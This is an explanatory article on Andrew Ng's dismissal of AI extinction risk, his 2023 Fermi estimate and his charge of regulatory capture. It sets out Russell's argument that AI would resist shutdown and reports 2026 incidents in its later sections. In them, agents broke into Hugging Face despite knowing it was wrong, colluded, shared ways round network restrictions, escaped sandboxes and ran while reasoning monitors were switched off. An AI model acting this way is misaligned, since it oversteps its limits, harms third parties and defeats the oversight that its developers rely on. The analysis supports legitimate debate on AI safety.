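# Andrew Ng on AI extinction risk and the regulation of frontier models

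## Who Andrew Ng is, and his 2015 comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist, teacher and entrepreneur who has argued since 2015 that fear of artificial intelligence (AI) wiping out humanity is misplaced. He wrote his doctoral thesis on helicopters that fly themselves and then taught at Stanford, where his group built a general-purpose robot called STAIR. The robot's hardest problem was perception, and Ng recalls in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that this led his group to deep learning, the training of large networks of simple mathematical functions on examples. He became the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and co-founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He later founded AI Fund, which builds start-ups, and DeepLearning.AI, a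 teaching company whose newsletter, The Batch, carries his letters on AI. Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) credits him with more than 200 papers and with popularising the term "agentic AI" for systems that carry out multistep work with tools.

Ng rejects fears about extinction risk, the chance that AI kills every human. People who take this risk seriously mostly expect the danger to come from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intent and people cannot stop or correct them. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are usually also among the most expensive to train. Some AI models are open, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their weights, the numbers set during training. Ng usually calls these models "open source". A developer cannot recall an open model once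 people have copied it, which is one reason arguments about extinction often become arguments about openness.

Ng has not softened his view of AI extinction warnings. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that they are "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). His best-known expression of this view is his 2015 comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

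### How the remark took shape

In early 2015, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were publicly warning about AI, and journalists asked Ng for his view. Garling (2015) published Ng's answer on 2 February in the magazine Backchannel, in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*. Ng called the hype about "evil killer robots" an unnecessary distraction, but he did not mention Mars.

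Ng made the comparison later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion, now available on its sister site Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people may have colonised Mars, and pollution there may be killing them. Somebody might then ask how he could fail to care about the dying. He answered that working on the problem today would not be productive.

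By March 2016 he had a shorter version. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him telling a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer on the website Quora, Ng added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" These later lines are punchier, but they drop the Fusion interview's point about what a researcher can usefully work on and address what is worth worrying about at all.

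Ng's joke rested on several independent claims. He held that the software of 2015 offered no path to human-level AI, that intelligence is different from sentience, that any danger was perhaps hundreds of years off, and that nobody could work on it productively yet.

### From mapping inputs to human-level AI

Ng told Garling that deep learning was very good at one thing, learning to map an input, such as a picture, to an output, such as a caption. Learning concepts was "going to be hard". He told Fusion that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". In his Quora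 answer, he also named the scarcity of suitable labelled data as a bottleneck, because almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer.

Ng's observation about data has held up better than his conclusion. Language models are still trained on vastly more text than any person reads, but machines have advanced a long way without learning as humans do. Developers got around the shortage of labels by training models to predict the next word of a text. The text itself contains the right answer, so almost any writing can serve as training material. This is still a mapping from input to output. Developers then added reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and receives a reward for success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*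 (2026), that has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

Ng did see some of this coming. On Quora he was excited about learning from unlabelled data, and he said that everyone hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a danger hundreds of years away, because if nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come, nobody can rule out that it comes in ten years.

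### Why the danger does not require sentience

"There's a big difference between intelligence and sentience," Ng told Garling, and software becoming more intelligent doesn't mean it is about to become sentient, or able to feel. Critics can accept all of this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes an argument that doesn't depend on feelings in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum. He argues that a very capable machine given any objective will work out that a shutdown could prevent it from reaching that objective, and will take steps against one. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, would resist being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee once it was off, not because it feared death.

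More intelligence would not necessarily bring better goals, either. Russell cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if engineers make a self-driving car better at driving, it will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong made a similar objection to Ng's choice of words in a thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One wrote that AIs "don't turn evil" but deviate from their intended programming. Another thought even this made AIs sound too human. In that commenter's view, the program runs as its programmers wrote it, and the problem is that what they wrote differs from what they value.

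Ng is right about sentience, then, but this does little to answer Russell. A better objection would be that real systems may not pursue one fixed objective as single-mindedly as Russell's argument supposes, or may not become able to defeat people who try to stop them. Systems do already act in ways nobody intended, though on a far smaller scale than Russell fears. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, pointed to AI systems that had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published reports on such incidents. We can recognize that these systems did something unintended without settling whether they feel anything.

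### Whether anyone could have started in 2015

Russell also answers the Mars comparison, arguing that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes to prepare as well as on how far off the problem is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

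Russell's asteroid analogy is an imperfect match for AI in 2015, because astronomers can compute an orbit, whereas Ng could see no path from the software of the time to the danger. Russell's other analogy handles this better. He imagines a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. Ng's Mars comparison is persuasive partly because nobody expects billions of people to move there, but companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. Ng himself was running research at one of those companies.

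Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether Ng was denying the danger or only saying that he had nothing useful to do about it. One defended the milder reading, arguing that Ng's statement "I don't know how to productively work on that" was accurate, in the ordinary sense of "productive", even for someone who had looked into the issue. The person who started the thread replied that Ng had picked a problem it would be absurd to work on, and so was suggesting that the worry itself was ridiculous. There is evidence for both readings. Ng told the 2016 conference that he did not object to committees studying the question, though he did not want to sit on one. On Quora, however, he wrote that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policy makers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom", which implies that the danger is not real. The milder reading fits the Fusion interview, but most of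 what he said later fits the harsher one.

Even the milder claim looks doubtful now. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from people's comparisons of its behaviour, partly because objectives that programmers write by hand can miss what people want. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. Ng could reply that the work was not possible until deep learning improved, and that it does not settle how to control a machine more capable than the people judging it. But it was useful work on part of the problem, published two years after Ng said he could see none to do.

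### Jobs as the nearer worry

Ng wanted people to work instead on technology's challenge to labour. He told Garling that this was the biggest problem technology had posed for centuries, and gave the example of 3.5 million American truck drivers whose jobs self-driving cars might affect. He told Fusion that smart machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he predicted that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years", and he suggested a basic income or, since America might not be ready for one, paying people to study.

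He has since changed his mind. On the Las Vegas panel in August 2026, he said that the story about AI and jobs "gets blown out of proportion", and cited a chief executive's survey in which AI had actually replaced only 1.4% of laid-off workers. Buntz compares this with a Gallup study from early 2026, in which 1% of people out of work after a layoff gave AI or automation as the reason. These figures miss jobs that employers never advertise, and people who lose a job may not know why, but they are far below what Ng expected in 2015. His record as a forecaster is rather mixed, because he expected job losses too soon and underestimated how quickly AI in general would progress.

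### How far off human-level AI is

In 2015 Ng put evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and in 2019 he told Stanford News much the same about general intelligence. By 2026 his estimate for general intelligence had fallen to decades. That February he told Fast Company that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* quotes him as saying that, by this definition, "we are closer than before, yet many decades away". In a letter in The Batch, *Don't Believe the Hype*, he wrote that AGI is "still decades away or longer". He complains that some businesses have lowered the bar for what counts as AGI, and in another letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he proposed a new version of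 the Turing test to check claims of AGI.

In Las Vegas, Ng gave as his reason that people have accumulated context from decades of conversation and from a deep understanding of their own businesses. He saw no "plausible path for AI to close that context advantage for many decades". His evidence was that AI, when asked to brainstorm, offers one or two decent ideas among several ridiculous ones. That is a fair description of a weakness in 2026, but it does not show how long the weakness will last.

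Measured AI capabilities have been rising quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Newsroom America reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, an eightfold rise in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

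Ng has a decent answer to this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. The measure therefore leaves out most of the context that Ng has in mind. Models also lag in judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Ng's view of current models, but to justify "many decades" he needs a reason why the gap should close slowly when others have closed fast.

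The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects no such delay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

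Their largest piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Either AI is moving much faster than they had thought or the estimate is off. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

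The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives Ng more support. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047. These answers predate METR's autumn findings, and the milestone differs slightly from Ng's, since his definition includes learning to drive a truck. "Decades away" is still a respectable opinion on this evidence. But on the same assumption, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, and a one-in-four chance within thirteen years is a very different prospect from overpopulation on Mars.

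AI may also become dangerous before it meets Ng's definition. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, yet humans still decide whether chimpanzees survive. Similarly, an AI could lack an employee's feel for the business and still be very good at breaking into its computers. In Las Vegas, Hinton gave the example of a computer worm that researchers at the University of Toronto had made with language models. A conventional worm looks for the same security flaw everywhere, but this one finds new flaws as it spreads.

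## The 2023 estimate of a one in ten million chance of extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Russell, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton for deep learning.

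Ng answered within days. "I have to admit, I don't get it," he wrote on Twitter, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in The Batch, he accepted that AI brought risks such as bias, job losses and concentration of power, but he could not see how it would lead to extinction. The fear reminded him of old panics about new technology, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. He conceded that the fear of AI was more intense and had the support of scientists he respected, so he promised to talk to people who saw the danger and report back.

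That June he discussed the subject with Hinton. According to AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus like the one climate scientists have reached. Hinton said that as long as researchers disagree, others can pick whichever opinion suits them. He thought chatbots understand what they are saying, and he wanted researchers to settle that question too.

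Ng reported his findings in October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch. Some people had told him that a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon. Others feared that AI might wipe out humans inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". In December he gave the US Senate a more specific argument of his own.

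### Three steps

On 6 December 2023, Ng took part in a U.S. Senate forum on AI's gravest risks. The Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen outside participants, including Bengio, Russell and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, recommended assessing catastrophes with Fermi estimates. A Fermi estimate is a rough figure that someone reaches by splitting a question into steps, guessing each one and multiplying. He gave an example, the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction in the next hundred years:

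1. One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For example, somebody asks it to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that the best way is to get rid of people. Ng put this at less than 0.1%, because advanced systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to spot the rogue system and stop it. Ng put this at less than 1%, because companies, universities and society in general were getting better at identifying AI risks.
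3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by getting access to nuclear weapons or by manipulating people into using them. Ng put this at less than 1% as well, because of the safeguards around such weapons. He thought that killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable.

Multiplying the three gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million. Ng added that at this rate we should expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

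Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, so treating one in ten million as his considered forecast would be unfair. He wanted the government to fund agencies such as the Department of Energy to make better estimates. But he wrote that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small", so his reasons for the three guesses matter even if the exact figures are unimportant.

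The billion-year figure is the least useful part of the estimate because it depends on the risk staying the same for ten million centuries. People who worry about AI think the danger is concentrated in the period when humans first build machines more capable than themselves.

### How much the answer depends on the guesses

Someone less confident than Ng might put the three steps at 10%, 50% and 10%. The product is 0.5%, or one in 200, which is 50,000 times Ng's estimate. The first step accounts for a factor of 100, the second for 50 and the third for 10. With eight billion people alive, Ng's estimate implies an average of 800 deaths a century, which a government could reasonably ignore. It could not reasonably ignore the average of 40 million implied by the higher estimate.

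The less confident guesses are only an illustration. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, which is a problem for Ng's method too. He supports each guess with a sentence or two, which may be enough to show that a step is unlikely but can hardly show that its probability is 0.1% rather than 10%.

Multiplying the numbers is also valid only if the second is the chance that other systems fail to stop the rogue *given that* a top system has already gone rogue, and the third assumes that both earlier steps have happened. Ng's reasons are mostly about normal conditions. If a leading system adopted a murderous goal, something would have gone badly wrong with its developer's training and testing, and other developers might be using the same methods. Suppose that two systems each have a 0.1% chance of going rogue. The chance that both do so is one in a million if the causes are independent,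 but one in a thousand if the only cause is a flaw they share. Similarly, an AI that had already got past every other AI and the people running them would probably be unusually capable, and so more likely than most to manage the third step.

Ng estimated the risk of only one scenario, and the total risk is higher if there are others. He acknowledged that the rogue AI might not be a top system. He listed AI-enabled bioweapons as a separate danger, but gave no number for them. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the same forum that someone might deliberately instruct a powerful AI to put its own survival first. He also thought that humans might lose control gradually, as organisations handed more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, in which case there might never be a single rogue system for the others to catch.

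### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had made a much more detailed estimate of this type in 2021. His paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It divides this scenario into steps and gives each a probability conditional on the steps before it.

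| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as hacking or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
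| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total of about 5% is 500,000 times Ng's figure. His estimate is broader than Ng's because he also counts catastrophes in which humans permanently lose power but survive. But even if only one in a hundred of the catastrophes he counts killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 5,000 times Ng's figure.

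Much of the gap comes from the initial failure each scenario requires. Ng's requires an AI whose goal involves wiping out humanity. Carlsmith's condition is much easier to meet, because the AI only has to have some other goal that power would help it achieve. Russell's coffee machine, which resists being switched off, illustrates the same idea.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his figures were shaky. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%.

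He also explained how an estimate with many steps can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the total. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. The conclusion can also come true without all the steps, so he regarded his figure as a lower bound. As a check, he redid the argument with three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

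Some of his doubts support Ng's position. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such predictions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and he expected this to influence his judgement.

A more recent example shows that an estimate can depend heavily on choices made outside its steps. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 forum post, Liam Robins worked through eleven claims about AI and got a 42% chance of doom, up from 37.5% a year earlier. His final answer rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because he discounted the result of that calculation less heavily. He now gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters and 40% to his own calculation, a split he admits is largely arbitrary.

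### Rare disasters

To explain why other people's estimates were so high, Ng quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about the chance of a tsunami will picture tsunamis and tend to overestimate it. Ng argued that if the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.0001%, anyone asked to estimate it is likely to give a higher figure.

This is a good reason to distrust an average of people's gut feelings, but it doesn't show whether the risk is small. The bias Ng describes makes people overestimate *very unlikely* events, and the dispute is about whether AI extinction is one of them.

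One might expect superforecasters to resist this bias better than most people. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. These figures are well below those of AI experts and the public, as Ng would predict. They are also far higher than one in ten million, although they cover any outcome in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, not only extinction. Robins only partly trusts superforecasters because they have badly underestimated AI progress. For example, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

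### Who has to prove what

Ng also said that most arguments for AI extinction risk amount to "it could happen", and that he could not prove AI won't cause extinction, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

He is right that nobody can prove this. But Bengio was asking developers to do something more achievable, to show with scientific evidence that a particular system is safe enough before they release it. He compared this to the rules for new drugs. A drug company can't prove that its product will never hurt anyone, but it can run trials. Developers can also run trials on AI systems, which nobody can do with aliens.

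Ng's objection has more force against Russell. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell wanted developers to prove, at a minimum, that their systems will not do certain things, such as copy themselves or break into other computers. Nobody knew how to prove that about a large language model, as Russell more or less acknowledged when he said that the models' internal workings are largely impossible to understand. He thought this was a reason to hold the models back, but Ng would see the requirement as effectively a ban.

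The three strongest warnings at the forum differed in how far they went. Russell said that building artificial general intelligence without knowing how to control it would bring catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction". Bengio thought that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", although he accepted limits on how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. One of his reasons was that developers train AI by rewarding good behaviour but can't check which goals the system has learned. It might come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to keep the reward coming.

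Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave the strongest warning. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) called extinction "the most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what people want. He also said that AI systems at the time posed no existential threat.

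None of the three gave a percentage or a sequence of steps with probabilities, so Ng's complaint about vagueness was partly fair. Bourgon in particular explained much more fully why humans might lose control than why all of them would then die. But they did say how an AI could end up with harmful goals, which Ng's statement addresses only briefly. He expects no rogue system because, he says, AI already knows what people want, but Bengio and Russell were worried about whether it would act on that knowledge.

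### What AI agents did in 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence on this question, and Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, summarised it well in *Halloween 2026* (2026). The article describes how agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were testing acted beyond their developers' intent. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work. Some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds and unethical.

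This seriously weakens Ng's argument for his first step. He relied on AI systems knowing that they should obey the law and avoid harm, but these agents cheated even though they knew this. It doesn't show that the figure of 0.1% is wrong, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and cheating on a test is far less extreme than wiping out humanity. OpenAI blamed training that had reinforced cheating, impossible tasks, and agents picking up goals from one another.

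The evidence on the second step is mixed. Ng expected other AI systems to raise the alarm, but many of these agents helped each other, some at the risk of failing their own tasks. The Batch also reports that earlier, in May and June, OpenAI agents doing timed web research left around 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's network restrictions.

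Ng could reply that he had in mind rival systems and human experts watching for trouble, rather than teammates on the same task. Such monitoring seems to work when people use it. The Batch reports that, according to OpenAI, monitors that read a model's reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance. But OpenAI had not switched them on for these tests of hacking ability. A failure rate below 1% is hard to reconcile with a leading company leaving off such a defence, although people would presumably be more careful with a system they thought might kill them.

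Ng's case on the third step is as strong as it was in 2023. None of these incidents shows an ability to kill everyone or make the Earth uninhabitable, or anything close to it. The agents broke into a company's computers by trying a very large number of times, using flaws that a skilled human could also have found.

The Batch recommends better software engineering and safety practices, especially for models still in testing, rather than a pause in AI development. The Hugging Face break-in supports this advice because it resulted from ordinary failures with known remedies. Anthropic has since cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI has done the same for its riskier research. But the remedies existed before July and the companies had not used them, so the advice does not address what would make a company use them next time.

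In Las Vegas a few weeks after the break-in, Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks and said that a model trained on the public internet may become good at cyberattacks just as it becomes good at exams. But he objected, Buntz reports, to the idea of generative AI as "a separate species" capable of taking over the world.

### Cyberattacks and bioweapons

Ng's Senate statement also covered two dangers that don't require a rogue AI. On cybersecurity, he argued that defenders gain the most if AI makes software flaws easier to find, because they can fix them. He made an exception for unequal contests, such as a hostile state with advanced AI attacking a regional bank.

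The exception looks important after the incidents of 2026. The Batch reports that Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations during security tests, partly because of weak passwords and web services that required no login. Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems with passwords they had guessed or found, although Google says they stopped each time before finishing. Defenders did not need AI to find weaknesses like these, and the measures Hugging Face now recommends, such as isolated test environments and short-lived credentials, are standard practice. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the 17,600 actions the agents had taken in its systems. That supports Ng's call for investment in AI-enabled defences, but the analysis came after the break-in.

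On bioweapons, he argued that AI advice doesn't remove the difficulty of laboratory work, just as good training advice doesn't win anyone an Olympic medal. Most of the biologists he had asked seemed to agree. He expected AI to let rich drug companies produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before it let a poorly funded terrorist group make a dangerous organism, and he suggested that those cures would serve as an early warning.

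New cures are a sensible sign to watch for, but the warning could come late. Companies spend years on trials to show that a medicine is safe and effective, whereas a terrorist needs no approval. The abilities to design medicines and weapons may also arrive together. Russell told the forum about a study in which an AI system designed for drug discovery could also propose thousands of new, highly toxic compounds. Those were chemicals rather than organisms, and proposing a compound is much easier than making one, but the system did not have to produce cures first.

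## The charge that large AI companies spread fear to win regulation

Ng thinks people overestimate the chance of extinction partly because disasters are easy to picture and partly because some of the people giving the warnings stand to gain from them. He made the charge of self-interest most bluntly in an interview with the Australian Financial Review on 30 October 2023, five weeks before the Senate forum.

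Ng criticised the ideas that AI could make humanity extinct and that governments could make AI safer with burdensome licensing, under which a developer needs official permission before building or releasing a model. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him as saying that together they lead to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI, which would "crush innovation". He said some large tech companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists had made this fear "a weapon" to push for laws that would hurt open-source developers.

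According to the newspaper's headline, which appears in Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), Ng had accused the companies of "lying". Business Insider used the same word at the start of its report, but Ng does not use it in any of the remarks that Business Insider and SiliconANGLE quoted. The difference matters because a company can exploit a fear without lying if its leaders sincerely share that fear.

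### How a safety rule can protect large companies

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to serve themselves rather than the public. In Ng's version, fear makes politicians willing to demand licences or detailed reports from AI developers. Complying takes lawyers, tests and paperwork, and much of that costs the same however small the developer is. A large company can easily afford this, but a start-up may give up, and so may volunteers who work on open models.

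As a hypothetical example, if a licence cost every developer $2 million a year, the fee would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. A group of volunteers with $50,000 in donations would need forty times its income to pay it.

In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Washington think tank Center for Data Innovation, described this difference as a moat around established firms. He also warned that if the law holds the developers of an open model responsible for what other people do with it, contributors may stop sharing their work. Large companies had some reason to want a moat. In a memo leaked in May 2023, someone who was apparently a Google researcher warned that open-source AI was "quietly eating our lunch".

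But the effect depends heavily on whom the rule covers. If the $2 million licence applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, it would add at most 2% to that cost, and the start-up and the volunteers would pay nothing. They could still lose out indirectly if a large company stopped giving its models away because of the legal risk.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on the day of Ng's interview. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but not to obtain approval. Critics applied this argument to the order. Ala Shaabana, co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which develops open AI, incorrectly told TechNewsWorld that developers would need government approval for their models, and he predicted that only companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google would get through the red tape.

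Ng told the Senate that a company's duties should grow with its product's reach. He compared this to American workplace safety rules, which place more requirements on large employers than on small ones. A company whose chatbot has 100 million users should have to disclose more than a research project with 100 users, and can better afford to.

### Who gains from fear

In the same statement, Ng named three groups with an incentive to exaggerate. Large companies could use regulation to "pull up the ladder" behind them. Non-profits could raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured", and individuals could gain fame and speaker fees from their warnings. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he added entrepreneurs who play up the dangers of their own technology to interest investors. But he told the Senate that some people who promote these fears are sincere.

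That concession was necessary because Hinton had already replied to the newspaper interview. Hinton wrote that Ng was describing a "big-tech conspiracy", and cited his own departure from Google as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Ng had named nobody in the interview. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) includes Hinton and Bengio among the people his charge might cover, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a former student of Ng's, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The charge fits Altman and Hassabis, who were running companies that might profit from a licence, much better than it fits Hinton, who had just left such a company.

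Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from "some startup in a garage". This is a point about licensing, because a government that agreed with him could regulate the clusters without regulating small startups. But Musk had his own AI company by then, so Ng had some reason to be suspicious of him.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Ng but made a different argument. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. This argument doesn't depend on Hinton being insincere. Economists call such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who sincerely campaigned against Sunday alcohol sales in the United States and the illegal sellers who profited from the bans. LeCun's employer also had an interest in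 the outcome, since Meta was giving away its models.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, also thought that big tech was using the fear of extinction to promote its products and strengthen its position. But she and others argued that this fear distracted people from problems such as copyright theft and lost jobs. On that theory companies spread fear to avoid regulation, whereas Ng argued that they did it to obtain regulation. Companies could be trying to avoid some rules and obtain others, but a critic who accepts both theories can treat almost anything a company does as confirmation.

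### What a motive can show

Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is worthless as evidence, and a listener should return to whatever they believed before hearing it. They should not conclude that there is no danger. Similarly, a roofer's interest in selling repairs does not show that a roof is sound.

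Reassurance from people who profit from AI deserves the same skepticism. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because that industry was "getting ready to launch some products". Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) also reports that in July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Huang may be right, but his company sells most of the chips used to train large models, and few people would lose more from a slowdown.

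The charge is weakest against people with nothing to sell. Ng's category of attention-seekers is meant to cover some of them, and a retired scientist can enjoy being famous. But anyone who speaks memorably about AI gets attention for it, including Ng, who has compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, so this incentive doesn't help a listener tell a false warning from a true one.

### The dispute of August and September 2026

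Ng repeated the charge at the Las Vegas panel in August 2026. According to Buntz, he said the companies that had warned of extinction or mass unemployment were now lobbying against open models to "block software that is free for communities to use".

Hinton said that all industries would like to escape regulation, as tobacco had, and that the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that development is an accelerator and regulation a brake, whereas he preferred to think of regulation as the steering wheel. He and Ng therefore both distrusted the companies, but Ng thought they wanted regulation and Hinton thought they wanted to avoid it. Both may be partly right, because a company can welcome rules that restrain its competitors while fighting those that restrain it.

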